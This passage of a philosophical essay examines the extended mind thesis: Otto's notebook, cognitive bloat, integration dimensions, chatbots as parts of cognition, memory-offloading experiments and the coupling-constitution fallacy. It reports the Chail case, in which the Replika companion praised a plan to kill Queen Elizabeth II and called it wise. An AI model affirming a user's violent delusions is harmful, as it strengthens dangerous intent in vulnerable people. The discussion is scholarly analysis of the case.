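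The objection to requiring past endorsement seems weaker than the objection to dropping it. What has to happen for something to become a belief need not settle where the belief is afterwards. A will takes effect only if a person has signed it, but the will is still on paper. Also, if all beliefs require past endorsement, the condition applies to Inga's stored memories as well as to Otto's notes. Conscious endorsement then plays the same role for both, and the privileged boundary runs around consciousness, well inside the skull. Herbert Simon, whom Rupert discusses, similarly put long-term memory on a par with outside records and counted only the processes that search them as fundamental to the mind. Simon's view keeps the notebook out of Otto's mind, but it gives no basis for treating the notebook differently from Inga's memory. For that, Rupert has to rely on his principle that we should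 disturb existing theory as little as possible.

### Keeping the directory out

The philosopher William Lycan, who was not endorsing extended cognition himself, suggested to Rupert that the person must have caused the outside record to exist, whether or not they were ever conscious of its contents. This condition would exclude the directory, because Otto wrote his notebook but did not compile the directory. It would also allow for beliefs that people acquire without noticing. Rupert answers that someone can create an enormous database by pressing a single key, then consult it constantly, easily and without question, without understanding any of its entries. Requiring the person to have grasped what the entries mean would bring back something like conscious endorsement, and even an unconscious grasp would have to be an inner one.

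Clark proposed in 1997 that an outside resource must be personally tailored to its user. Rupert objects that if Otto were a king who ordered his subjects to compile a telephone directory just for him, he would still not believe the numbers in it.

Critics call the general problem cognitive bloat. *Superdupersizing the Mind*, a later paper on it, reports that Clark conceded in 2008 that the original conditions were inadequate, while warning that abandoning them "opens the floodgates" to a mass of unwanted beliefs. Clark and Mark Rowlands each tried to solve the problem with the idea of a proper function, which is what a thing is for, given the history that explains why it exists. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because ancestral hearts did so, which is why hearts exist now. Rowlands proposed that a process is cognitive if it belongs to a subject and has the proper function of making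 information available to that subject. Some tools, like telescopes, have such functions too.

Clark applies a version of this idea to rain drumming on his window while he writes. The rhythm may help pace his thoughts, but the rain is only background, because it is not part of any system that evolution or people have selected or maintained to support thinking. Gesturing, by contrast, seems to stimulate parts of the brain involved in thinking, so the body's own output improves the process that produced it. Clark compares this to a turbocharger, which uses an engine's exhaust to make the engine more powerful and is still part of the engine.

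This approach deals with the rain but not with the directory. Publishers compile telephone directories to make information available, so a directory has the kind of function Rowlands describes. To exclude it, he has to say that it does not belong to the subject, and he explains belonging as integration into the subject's conscious life. But as *Superdupersizing the Mind* points out, people can also bring the contents of the Yellow Pages to consciousness. If Rowlands means something stronger by integration, he still has to say what it is.

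Some of the paper's other examples are less persuasive. George Orwell described a man who drinks because he feels he is a failure and then fails all the more because he drinks. This is a feedback loop, but the man's empty whisky bottles are not parts of his mind. Clark can reply that nobody makes or keeps whisky to support thinking. The example is a problem for him only if he also counts the side effects of systems that do support thinking as part of the mind, wherever those effects occur.

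### Degrees of integration

Kim Sterelny puts less weight on deciding which things are parts of a mind. In *Minds* (2010), he argues that cases like Otto's are extreme examples of a much more common practice, in which people make tools and gather information to support intelligent action. He does not think the extended picture is false, but he finds this wider one more helpful. He compares external supports by how much people trust them, how closely they are fitted to an individual, and whether one person uses them or many do.

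Heersmink's *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems* (2014) draws on Sterelny and others to propose eight dimensions of integration between a person and a thing. Information flow can run one way, as from a road sign to a driver, or both ways, or in a loop where each side keeps affecting the other. Reliability is how dependably the person and the thing work together, durability is how long they do so, and trust is how far the person relies on the information. Procedural transparency is how far someone can use the thing without attending to it, and informational transparency is how easily they can interpret what it contains. Individualisation is how far the thing suits its particular user, and transformation is how much using it has changed the way that person thinks. Because all eight describe a relation, a notebook can be scored only with respect to someone who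 uses it.

These dimensions give a better account of the directory than the four conditions do. Otto trusts it and can rely on it, but it is the same for everyone, information flows only one way, and using it has hardly changed how he thinks. It therefore scores much lower overall than his notebook, and we can explain the difference without mentioning conscious endorsement. The guidebook scores low on durability. A long marriage might score higher than the notebook, since each partner responds to the other. The altered notebook, however, scores almost as high as it did before the change. Otto carries it, trusts it and reads it as easily as before, and none of the eight dimensions directly concerns who wrote the entry.

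Heersmink does not claim that the dimensions yield a boundary. He says they are not necessary and sufficient conditions, does not rank them, and accepts that there is a grey area between embedded and extended systems. One person might keep a very personal diary but seldom open it, while another might use a search engine every hour, though it works the same way for everybody. Without weights for the dimensions, we cannot say which tool is better integrated with its user.

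A grey area is not itself an objection, because there could still be clear cases at both ends. But even a very high score measures only how closely a person and a thing work together. A defender of the embedded hypothesis can accept the score and say that Otto is closely integrated with a tool. To conclude that the notebook is part of his mind, we also need the claim that enough integration makes something a part, and the two sides disagree about that claim. The dimensions are still useful to psychologists, because experiments could vary each one.

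### Sources that generate their answers

In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought that the Internet would probably fail several of their conditions unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Many people now use chatbots in this way. The language models behind chatbots learn from a large body of text and generate new text in response to a question. Philosophers have asked whether such a model can be part of its user's mind and whether the model itself can be extended.

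Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) take up the question about the model in *ChatGPT, extended*, which describes Digital Andy, a system they built to answer questions about Clark's philosophy. They divided 58 of his publications, about 980,000 words, into passages and stored these in a database outside the model. When someone asks a question, a separate program finds the passages closest to it in meaning and gives them to the model along with the question. The arrangement is like Otto's, with the model in place of his brain and the database in place of his notebook.

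They nonetheless conclude that Digital Andy is not an extended system, and identify two important differences from Otto. When they disconnected the database and instructed the model to answer as Andy Clark, it answered some of their 20 test questions almost as well, probably because its training had included material on his work. Otto has no second copy of the museum's address in his head. Otto also decides to consult his notebook, whereas a separate program consults the database on the model's behalf. Smart and colleagues thereby suggest two requirements that the original list lacks. The outside store should supply something the inner one does not, and whoever has the extended mind should be the one consulting the store. The second requirement would count against a calendar assistant that rearranges its owner's meetings without being asked, but not against a chatbot that people consult when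 they choose or a model that could decide when to search a database.

In *The Extracted Mind*, Loock (2024) proposes an alternative to both the extended view and the organism-bound one. He argues that cognition is usually bounded but that advanced tools make it possible to extract some mental states, processes and skills from the person. If someone who used to write good letters now has a language model write them all, a defender of extension might say that this person still has the skill, which now involves both brain and machine. On the extraction hypothesis, the skill has moved into the machine and the person no longer has it.

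Zhao (2026), in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, tries to make such questions measurable by proposing that an AI system becomes part of a user's cognition when it meets three conditions. The first is bidirectional adaptation. The system must learn how this particular user makes decisions, and the user's thinking must change in ways that depend on this particular system, over at least six months. Zhao measures this by mutual information, which is roughly how much we can learn about the state of one from the state of the other. The threshold would come from measuring two people working together on the same task.

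Zhao also requires functional equivalence. Judges must be unable to tell the system's output from the user's, the system must handle new situations about as consistently as the user does, and its internal representations must reflect relations in the user's thinking, such as which things the user finds similar. If, for example, people predict their own scheduling decisions for the next day with 75 per cent accuracy, and individuals vary by about 8 per cent, the threshold for the system is 69 per cent.

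The remaining condition is causal coupling. If H is the user's cognitive state and A is the system's, then

P(Hₜ₊₁ | do(Aₜ := a′)) ≠ P(Hₜ₊₁),

which means that deliberately setting the system to a different state, a′, changes what the user is likely to think next. Rain on the window could pass this test, so Zhao adds that the effect must reflect what the system has learned about this user in particular.

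Zhao combines the scores for different cognitive functions into a ratio between 0 and 1, and classes systems below 0.2 as tools. Notebooks are tools on this scale because they only store information and do not adapt to their users. Otto's notebook, Clark and Chalmers's clearest case of extended cognition, is therefore only a tool, while a programming assistant that learns from its user might count as part of the user's cognition.

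Zhao says what would refute the proposal, which is an advantage. It would fail, for example, if systems stopped getting better at predicting their users for more than two years despite ten times as much data, or if users did not adapt to the systems at all. But a defender of the embedded hypothesis could accept that users and systems come to resemble and influence each other, and describe the result as a person with a tool that imitates the person well. Zhao replies that the defender must then identify something observable that the system lacks, but acknowledges that this demand assumes functionalism.

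Zhao also distinguishes moving a skill from losing it. If the letter-writer does worse alone, but the writer and the model together do at least as well as the writer once did alone, the skill has moved. If both the writer and the pair do worse on unfamiliar letters, the skill has decayed. Loock and Zhao could agree on all these measurements and still disagree about whether a skill that has moved belongs to the writer.

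In *Hallucinating with AI*, Osler (2025) considers what happens when the outside part is unreliable. She imagines LLM-Otto, who uses a chatbot instead of a notebook. The chatbot keeps a record of their conversations, is easy to reach, tailors its answers to him and has won his trust, so the pair scores high on dimensions like Heersmink's. Otto asks for his favourite places in New York, and the list includes a "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art" that does not exist. The chatbot might even supply a generated photograph of him there. Osler argues that the chatbot has then distorted Otto's remembering, not just given him false information, because the remembering takes place across the two of them.

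She also discusses a real case. Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had spent weeks discussing his plans with Sarai, an AI companion on the app Replika, which generated replies praising his training and calling his plan wise. After his arrest, an assessment found that he was suffering from psychosis. Osler argues that his delusions were distributed across him and the chatbot, which worked both as a tool for thinking and as something like another person who agreed with him. (Her argument does not license the assumption that people who have long conversations with chatbots are deluded, a presumption that Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, criticise.)

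The embedded hypothesis can also explain Chail's behaviour. He had a delusion, and a companion that never disagreed with him strengthened it. Friends can do the same without becoming parts of our minds, and Osler does not mention anything Chail did that only the distributed account would predict. Her case does show that the four conditions miss something, because they treat an outside source as a place where beliefs are stored, while Sarai's replies affected how firmly Chail held beliefs he already had.

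The imaginary Otto raises a different problem about trust, because he can automatically endorse an answer he has never accepted before. The museum's nonexistence is not itself the problem, since beliefs can be false, and Twin Otto wrongly believes that his museum is on 51st Street. When Otto reads an address he wrote down last year, he accepts something he has accepted before, and his trust in the page is much like Inga's trust in her memory. When he reads a generated answer for the first time, he may trust it just as much, but he is forming a belief rather than retrieving one. People also trust encyclopedias and doctors, and we do not say that they already believed what they are about to learn. Trust in a source that generates its answers therefore shows how readily someone will come to believe things, but very little about what they already believe.

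A defender of extension could reply that human memory also generates its contents. As Heersmink notes, memories in the brain blend and interfere with one another, so what Inga recalls is partly a reconstruction. If a chatbot would give Otto the same address whenever and however he asked, perhaps this is as good as storing it. This fits the version of the conditions that drops history and considers only present dispositions. But a language model may be disposed to give consistent answers to a vast number of questions that Otto has never thought about. On this version, if he would accept all those answers, he already believes them, and cognitive bloat is much worse than it was with the telephone directory.

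Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, give generated content a category of its own. They use the word "midtended" for processes that fall between what a person creates by their own intention and what an extended process produces. Another way to separate the cases would be to require that Otto endorsed the information in the past. An address he once gave a chatbot could then count as his belief when the chatbot repeats it, but a museum he never mentioned could not. However, a single reply can contain both in the same confident style, and Otto could not tell them apart, since he relies on the chatbot because he cannot remember which places he told it about.

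## Experiments on how people rely on outside memory

People remember less of something when they expect a computer to keep it for them. Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner reported this in *Google Effects on Memory* (2011), the starting point for most later experiments on the subject. In one experiment, people typed trivia statements into a computer, some believing that it would save the statements and others that it would erase them. When asked to write the statements down from memory, those who expected them to be erased wrote down more of them. In further experiments, 62 students at Columbia University were told after each statement whether the computer would erase it or save it in one of six folders, with names like "Facts" and "Items". People who expected to be able to look the information up again recalled less of it but were better at recalling where to find it.

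Couples often divide up what they need to remember, and the experiments suggest that people do the same with machines, adjusting what they learn to what they expect to have easy access to. This is evidence about easy access, one of Clark and Chalmers's conditions. It doesn't favour extended cognition over embedded cognition, because someone who regards the computer as a dependable tool also has good reason not to memorise what it stores.

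The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, cautioned that the study had not involved the internet, and that people might have done the same with notebooks or friends. This hardly weakens the argument about Otto, who keeps his information in a notebook.

### Which findings held up

Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 experiments from the two journals. When an article contained several studies, they repeated the first with a statistically significant result. In Sparrow, Liu and Wegner's article, that was an experiment on whether hard questions make people think of the internet. Participants answered 16 easy or 16 hard trivia questions, then named the colours of words on a screen while holding a six-digit number in mind. People tend to be slower to name a word's colour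 when its meaning is already on their minds. Sparrow and colleagues found that participants were slower with words like "Google" than with unrelated words, especially after hard questions.

Camerer and colleagues tested 104 people, added another 130, and found no significant effect. Sparrow objected that the replication had shown people the same words repeatedly and had them memorise one number for a whole block of words, whereas her participants had memorised a new number for each word. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, changed both features and replaced dated computer terms such as "Netscape". He tested 117 people and analysed the 89 who were 44 or younger. After hard questions, they took an average of 821 milliseconds to respond to computer words and 825 to respond to other words. He also noticed that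 the original article's main comparison, Google and Yahoo against Target and Nike, used only four of the 24 words participants had seen.

This part of the 2011 article now has little support. But people can habitually search online without automatically thinking of the internet whenever they are stuck. When Hesselmann asked his participants what they would normally do about a hard general knowledge question, 57 of the 78 who answered said they would look it up on the internet.

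The finding about saved and erased statements has fared better. In 2021, researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, repeated that experiment but began with a practice quiz in which, according to the California public broadcaster KQED, participants could refer to the file they had saved. After this, people who expected to have their notes remembered less than people who did not. When the practice round instead showed that saving was unreliable, the difference disappeared. A second experiment found the effect again with statements on ten different topics. So people remember less of what they save only if they have seen that they can rely on the file, and an experiment that omits this step may find no effect.

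### Deciding what to store outside

Relying on outside memory is a form of what psychologists call cognitive offloading, which means doing something physical to make a task less mentally demanding, such as writing the carried 2 above the next column in written arithmetic. In an influential 2016 account, which Riva (2025) summarises in *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure*, Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert propose that people decide whether to offload by assessing their own thinking, and that these assessments can be wrong. Someone may write down what they would easily have remembered, or trust their memory with something they will forget.

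Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil found that searching the internet makes people overestimate what they know. Adhikari's *Doom Researching* (2026) describes them as mistaking access to information for knowledge in the head. This is a mistake even if minds extend beyond the head, since a web page is still outside it. So a person's feeling of knowing something is poor evidence of whether it is stored inside or outside the head.

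Offloading also has benefits. The Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information* describes experiments by Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone in which students studied one file, saved it or closed it without saving, and then studied another. They remembered more words from the second file if they had saved the first. Another study, with 48 students, found the same benefit, but it disappeared when the researchers told students that the save might not work. *Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory* (2021) replicated the benefit, though in one of its three experiments people also had poorer memory of what they had saved.

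Another cost of offloading is that people may misremember more. *Offloading information to an external store increases false recall* (Lu, Kelly and Risko, 2020) reports three experiments in which participants studied and wrote down lists of words that all suggest one missing word, as "bed", "tired" and "dream" suggest "sleep". Participants who expected to have their lists during recall remembered fewer of the studied words than those who did not, and more often "recalled" the missing one. They had apparently kept the general meaning of the list but lost the particular words, which would make it hard for them to notice if the list itself changed.

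### Words that someone else added

Kim Sterelny suggests that people guard their notes against interference, and researchers can test this by tampering with the notes. *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation* (Risko, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments that did so. In the first, 72 students heard lists of about 20 words and typed each word into a file. The screen then went blank while they counted backwards in sevens for 30 seconds. When the file reappeared, they wrote down the words they had heard, consulting the file if they wished, and rated how confident they were that each word had been on the list. The file was left unaltered for the first three lists. On the fourth, while the students were counting, a researcher typed an extra word, unrelated to the others, at the top or in the middle of the file.

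All 72 students wrote down the extra word. Their average confidence that they had heard it was 79 per cent when it was in the middle of the list and 46 per cent when it was at the top, compared with 89 per cent for the words they had heard. The researchers then told them that someone might have added a word, and asked them to pick it out. Only 28 per cent succeeded when it was in the middle and 53 per cent when it was at the top, although guessing would have succeeded just 5 per cent of the time or so.

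But students could write a word down without believing that it was on the list. Nineteen of them wrote down the extra word and gave it a confidence rating of zero. They may have thought that the task was to copy the file, or they may have trusted the file over their own sense that the word was unfamiliar. All the students wrote the extra word down, and many of them, though far from all, said they believed it was on the list.

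The third experiment, with 120 students, separated these more cleanly by showing the words one at a time and asking whether each had been on the list, while students still had their files. They accepted the extra word 77 per cent of the time when it was at the top and 78 per cent when it was in the middle, and accepted genuine words 98 per cent of the time. So about a fifth rejected a word in their own file, presumably because they remembered enough of the list to doubt it. Few people are as guarded as Sterelny expects, at least with a file they have no reason to suspect, but they do not endorse its contents fully automatically either.

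These students were in nearly the same position as Otto would be if someone changed his notebook overnight. They had made the record themselves, it was in front of them, and they had relied on it successfully three times. But the extra word lacked past endorsement, because they had never heard or typed it. Most of them accepted it anyway, which suggests that past endorsement makes only a modest difference to how people treat a record. People with the worst memories meet the condition of automatic endorsement most easily because they have less to check a record against, so Otto, given his illness, would probably accept the altered address more readily than the students accepted the extra word.

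In the second experiment, 40 students used their files as before and then, after another round of counting, took a surprise test without them. They said the extra word had been on the final list 60 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for words that really had been on it and 2.5 per cent for completely new words. In the third experiment, students said this of the extra word 45 or 50 per cent of the time, depending on its position, and of genuine words 70 per cent of the time. By the time they were tested, many students had the researcher's word in their own memories, so taking the file away no longer removed it.

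The experiment does not show when the students' beliefs changed. On Clark and Chalmers's view, if a belief does not require past endorsement, a student acquired a false belief when the researcher typed the word, while the student was still counting backwards. On the organism-bound view, the student acquired it on reading the file. The results fit both accounts because every measurement came after the reading. Testing the students earlier would not help much, because they would have had to answer without the file. Most would surely have failed to mention the extra word, and a defender of the extended view would say that the test had cut them off from part of their memory.

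### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

A chatbot's answer is usually something the person has never recorded or endorsed, so willingness to accept it differs from trust in one's own list. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured this willingness with seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

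In the first study, 121 people answered the questions alone, and 238 others could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o chatbot as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. Participants consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed its answer 93 per cent of the time if it was right and 80 per cent if it was wrong.

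The figure of 80 per cent exaggerates how far the chatbot misled people, because many would have given the same wrong answers unaided. People without the chatbot got only 46 per cent of the questions right, while those with access to it got 71 per cent right when it was accurate and 32 per cent when it was not. The fall from 46 to 32 per cent is a better measure of the harm, though it averages over all the questions, including the many on which nobody opened the chat. In the second study, with 485 people, those who used the chatbot at least twice and were under no time pressure got 80 per cent right when it was accurate and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first study they rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, against 65 for those working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

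Participants who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers, and those who trusted AI more were more likely to follow them. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking used the chatbot less and did better on the questions it got wrong, but once they had consulted it, they were not reliably better at rejecting its mistakes. People followed wrong answers about as often with a 30-second limit per question (72 per cent of the time) as without one (75 per cent). In the third study, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and told them after each question how they had done, which seems to have made them less likely to follow wrong answers but did not stop them from doing so. Over all three studies, people accepted faulty answers 73 per cent of the time and overruled them 20 per cent of the time, according to Kyle Orland's report in Ars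 Technica, *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

Participants were not necessarily foolish to follow the chatbot. In the first two studies nobody told them how often it was wrong, and people who have found such systems good at short puzzles have some reason to rely on them. We also can't tell from the final answers whether someone accepted a reply without thinking or checked it badly and agreed. Only those who accepted it without thinking meet the condition of *automatic* endorsement on Clark and Chalmers's list.

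The conditions can hold for one user of a system and fail for another. In the second study, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or never, so for them it fails the test of constant use, however good it is. Clark and Chalmers could accept this, since they said much the same about personal organisers. But it means there is no general answer to whether chatbots are parts of people's minds, and finding out whose minds might include one would take a survey of how people use them.

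Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Shaw and Nave add the AI as System 3, which they call "an active participant in cognitive processes". Yet they also say that people who adopt its answers uncritically surrender their own reasoning. If the chatbot's reasoning were part of the user's own, the user would have surrendered nothing. The rates of acceptance do not help us choose between these descriptions, because the behaviour is the same under both. Students accepted a word in their own files 78 per cent of the time, and participants followed a chatbot's wrong answer 80 per cent of the time. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but a file of one's own notes is much more like a memory than a chatbot is, and the rates do not reflect this difference.

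All of these experiments also took place within a single session, whereas Otto has relied on his notebook for years. Riva proposes studying longer habits by letting people get used to an AI system and then taking it away, to see which abilities depended on it. This would test constant use far better than counting how often students open a chat window. If people did much worse afterwards, it would show that they had come to depend on the system, but not that the system had been part of their thinking. People also read much worse without their reading glasses, and hardly anyone concludes that the glasses are part of their thinking.

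## Influencing a mental process versus being part of it

Adams and Aizawa argue that notebooks and pencils aid thinking but are not part of it. Their clearest example of the difference is muscle contraction. When someone bends an arm, nerve endings release a neurotransmitter at the neuromuscular junction, where nerve meets muscle, and the muscle contracts. The release causes the contraction, but it happens in the nerve and is not part of the contraction. Adams and Aizawa accuse defenders of extended cognition of moving, without argument, from the claim that something influences a mental process to the claim that it is part of that process. They call this the coupling-constitution fallacy.

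The charge is against an argument for extended minds, so it could be correct even if minds do extend. To show that minds don't extend, Adams and Aizawa also need an account of what cognition is and where it happens.

### Coupled processes and cognitive systems

In *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, Adams and Aizawa distinguish two forms of the argument that the mind extends beyond the head. The simple form describes a causal loop between a person and a thing and then treats the whole loop as thinking. The other relies on the idea of a cognitive system. They find the simple form in Robert Wilson's discussion of Rush Hour, a puzzle in which people slide wooden rectangles around a frame. Wilson says that the thinking is not "squirreled away inside us". They also find it in Raymond Gibbs's view that a windsurfer's intentions belong to the person, the board and the surroundings together, and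 in Clark's account of how academics write papers. They suspect that Alva Noë makes the same argument in his remarks on doing sums with pencil and paper. They reply that a spinning bowling ball and the surface of the alley together knock down the pins, yet the spinning does not extend into the alley.

Few writers draw this inference explicitly, and Adams and Aizawa admit that those they accuse of it usually deny it. Wilson may mean only that the player's thinking develops through handling the board. If so, they say, he has given no argument that the thinking extends to the board.

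The other form of the argument first treats the brain and the things it interacts with as one cognitive system, then concludes that cognition goes on throughout that system. Tim van Gelder argued that the brain, the body and the environment constantly change one another and so make up one cognitive system. Clark and Chalmers called a person linked with an outside object a cognitive system, and Clark later described people with their tools as cyborgs. Wilson's example is Kanzi, a bonobo who communicates through a keyboard of 256 symbols and can remember and do far more with it than without it. Adams and Aizawa grant for the sake of argument that Kanzi and his keyboard form a cognitive system, but deny that cognition therefore goes on in the keyboard. Similarly, an air-conditioning system contains a thermostat, a compressor and a fan, but not every process in it is air-conditioning. Perhaps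 the cooling of air as it passes over the coils is, but the opening and closing of a circuit in the thermostat is not.

This is the better objection because it concedes more to the other side. It also applies inside the skull. The brain's blood vessels are part of a system that thinks, but nobody considers blood flow a thought. So a process isn't cognitive just because it occurs in part of a cognitive system, whether that part is a keyboard or an artery.

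In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams (not Aizawa's co-author Fred Adams) and Maher deny that the main argument for extension has the form the charge requires. On their reading, the argument is that Otto and the notebook make up a third thing, a larger system, and that the notebook is part of this system because it interacts with the rest as closely as an inner memory would. Nobody, they say, argues that the notebook is part of Otto because it is coupled to him. They also think the joke about the pencil depends on a badly chosen sum. Someone who writes "2 + 2 = 4" already knows the answer and is only recording it, whereas in long multiplication the written figures help to produce the answer.

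This is a fair account of how Clark and Chalmers argue. It makes their argument depend entirely on the comparison with an inner memory, since coupling alone is now insufficient. Adams and Maher concede that coupling alone is not enough, using the example of Nat, a bungee jumper. His body and the cord form a tightly coupled system while he falls, but none of his thinking happens in the cord.

### Meaning that nobody assigned

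Adams and Aizawa say that if coupling does not make a thing part of someone's thinking, then the nature of the thing must do so. They propose a two-part mark of the cognitive.

Cognitive processes must involve non-derived content, which is meaning that a state has without anyone assigning it. A white flag's content is derived, because it means surrender only by agreement, and people could agree on a yellow one instead. Adams and Aizawa think that thoughts about birds or trees get their meaning from some natural relation to them, perhaps a kind of causal dependence. Convention could hardly be responsible, because people would first have to pick out the brain state they were giving a meaning to. We can tell that Jones wants to go to a certain restaurant from what she says and from seeing her look up the address, but we still don't know which state of her brain carries the wish.

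Adams and Aizawa also hold that cognitive processes must be causal processes of certain kinds. They admit that scientists understand these poorly, but they point to regularities such as Weber's law, by which the smallest difference people can notice grows in proportion to the size of the stimulus. Tools such as DVD players, cameras and radios process information too, but each works on different principles from the others and from a brain.

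Inga's memory of the museum's address meets both conditions, since nobody assigned the memory its meaning and her brain stores and retrieves it in the ways that psychologists study. Otto's notebook meets neither, because the words "53rd Street" depend on the conventions of English and ink on paper does not behave like a human memory. A pencil fails more completely because it has no content at all, though the figures it leaves on the page have content by convention. The Tetris shapes also fail because, in Adams and Aizawa's view, they are the blocks that the player has to rotate rather than representations of them.

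Adams and Aizawa call the resulting position contingent intracranialism. It holds that human cognitive processes in fact occur within the brain and interact with tools that are not cognitive, though this need not be so. They would accept that some people's cognition extended beyond the organism if engineers replaced the light-sensitive cells of the retina with synthetic ones that worked in the same way, provided that perception is cognitive and starts at the retina.

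Some of their evidence is out of date. They wrote that brains could process language and recognise faces, but computers, phones and other electronics could not. Phones now recognise faces and chatbots process language, so the case has to rest on *how* brains do these things, which scientists know much less about.

Clark objected to the requirement of non-derived content with the example of someone who solves a problem by picturing two overlapping circles. The overlap stands by convention for what two groups have in common, yet the picturing is plainly part of the thinking. Adams and Aizawa reply that the convention is only part of how the image came about and does not give it its meaning. In the same way, people have mental images of cars only because someone invented cars, but the inventors did not assign those images their meaning.

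The comparison with cars is not quite apt, because an image of a car would be an image of a car whatever people had agreed, while the overlap between the circles would be just a shape to someone who had never learned the convention. If the picture counts as thinking because the person who forms it understands it, then a drawn diagram that the same person understands would seem to count equally. Adams and Aizawa therefore have good reason to insist that the imagined circles have a meaning of their own.

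### Whether every part must qualify

Clark answers this line of attack in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, starting with a joke to match theirs. Why did the V4 neuron, a cell in a monkey's visual cortex, think there was a spiral? Because it was coupled to the monkey. The answer is absurd because no single neuron thinks, but that is no reason to deny that the neuron takes part in the monkey's seeing. Clark says that Otto already thinks, and that coupling determines whether the notebook is part of the system that does his thinking or just something that system uses. He never meant that coupling makes the notebook itself think. Adams and Aizawa need coupling for this purpose too. If they found a component of exactly the right nature, they would still have to say whose mind it belonged to, and it is hard to see how they could do that without appealing to some causal link.

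Clark also doubts that every part of a cognitive process needs non-derived content. Adams and Aizawa had written that it was unclear to what extent each cognitive state must involve such content, and Clark took this to leave room for the notebook. They answered that they had meant that small elements, such as the punctuation in a sentence of thought, might lack it. A process with no non-derived content at all, they said, is not cognitive. Clark replies that when Otto reads an entry, the process includes Otto, whose brain supplies plenty of non-derived content. Similarly, a moral agent must be able to consider the good of others, but we don't require this of every part of the agent.

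Between readings, Otto's notebook lies in his pocket. Clark compares it to the brains of imaginary Martians, which store pictures of pages they have seen so that they can call them up and read them later. The words in these pictures have only conventional meaning, yet Clark expects us to count them as part of the Martians' minds. He thinks only prejudice would make us treat Otto differently.

So the result depends on whether the requirement applies to the whole process or to each of its parts. If the whole process must involve non-derived content, long multiplication on paper passes, because the person understands the figures. If every part must involve it, down to the smallest, much of the brain's activity fails, since the release of a neurotransmitter means nothing by itself. Adams and Aizawa need something in between. They could require non-derived content only of whatever serves as a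 representation in a cognitive process. This would exclude the notebook entry but not the neurotransmitter, which represents nothing. It would also exclude the Martians' stored pages, but Adams and Aizawa could accept that, since they agree that being in the head is not what makes something cognitive. Clark's example would then persuade only those who share his view of the Martians.

Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, thinks the remaining condition, about causal processes, confuses what is typical with what is required. Psychologists mostly study human beings, and an animal that kept information in a different way could still have a memory, just as Sprevak's Martians could still have minds. Adams and Aizawa say only that findings such as the capacity limits of human memory should guide us in deciding what memory is, not that all memory must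 have those limits. But the looser this guidance is, the less clearly it excludes the notebook.

They also argue that tools have too little in common for any science to cover them. People can make tools out of anything and on any principle, whereas the brain contains only a limited number of kinds of processing. This is persuasive against a science of all tools, but a defender of extension needs only a narrower theory, such as one of how people calculate with written numerals, where errors are regular and there is a standard way of learning.

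### Whether the charge assumes a boundary

Piredda thinks that defenders of extension should embrace the inference instead of denying it. Two properties can be distinct even if one guarantees the other. Having kidneys is not the same as being a chordate (the group of animals that includes vertebrates), but it may guarantee being one as a matter of natural law. Similarly, the right sort of coupling might guarantee that a thing is part of a cognitive system. Piredda says that this looks like a fallacy only to people who already assume that the system ends where the individual does. Without that assumption, we need another way to find the system's boundaries, and causal links are the obvious guide.

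Piredda is right that Adams and Aizawa have not shown that no kind of coupling could be enough. But their example does not assume that the individual is the boundary. The nerve and the muscle are both inside one person, yet the release of the neurotransmitter is not part of the contraction. Piredda agrees that coupling alone is not enough. The connection must be reliable, and it must feed the person's own output back into the thinking, as Clark said gesturing does. She also relies on Clark's minimal mark of the cognitive, on which a process is cognitive if it supports intelligent behaviour.

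Digestion also supports intelligent behaviour, so this mark of the cognitive needs tightening. Adams and Aizawa complain more generally that their opponents count anything that does a certain job as cognitive. A person watching a garage door can keep it from closing on people, and so can a light beam that detects obstructions. Psychologists want to know how the person does it, but they aren't interested in the beam. Piredda's account is best read as a proposal about how to classify, as she says herself, and we should accept it if it leads to better explanations. The inference from coupling therefore still needs independent support.

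Don Ross and James Ladyman object to the terms of the charge. In their philosophy of science, as the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2015) summarises it, relations that scientists describe mathematically are more fundamental than objects. Adams and Aizawa had compared the mind to the metal strip in a thermostat, which expands and contracts with the room's temperature, though the expansion does not extend into the room. Ross and Ladyman reply that this talk of one thing being inside another is "irreducibly metaphorical" and that no one could translate it into physical theory. According to a summary by Menary, quoted in *The Ambiguity of "Constitution"* (2010), a post on the blog The Bounds of Cognition, they argue that mature sciences such as physics and economics do not distinguish causes from constituents. Menary also reports Susan Hurley's milder complaint that philosophers use the distinction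 without explaining it.

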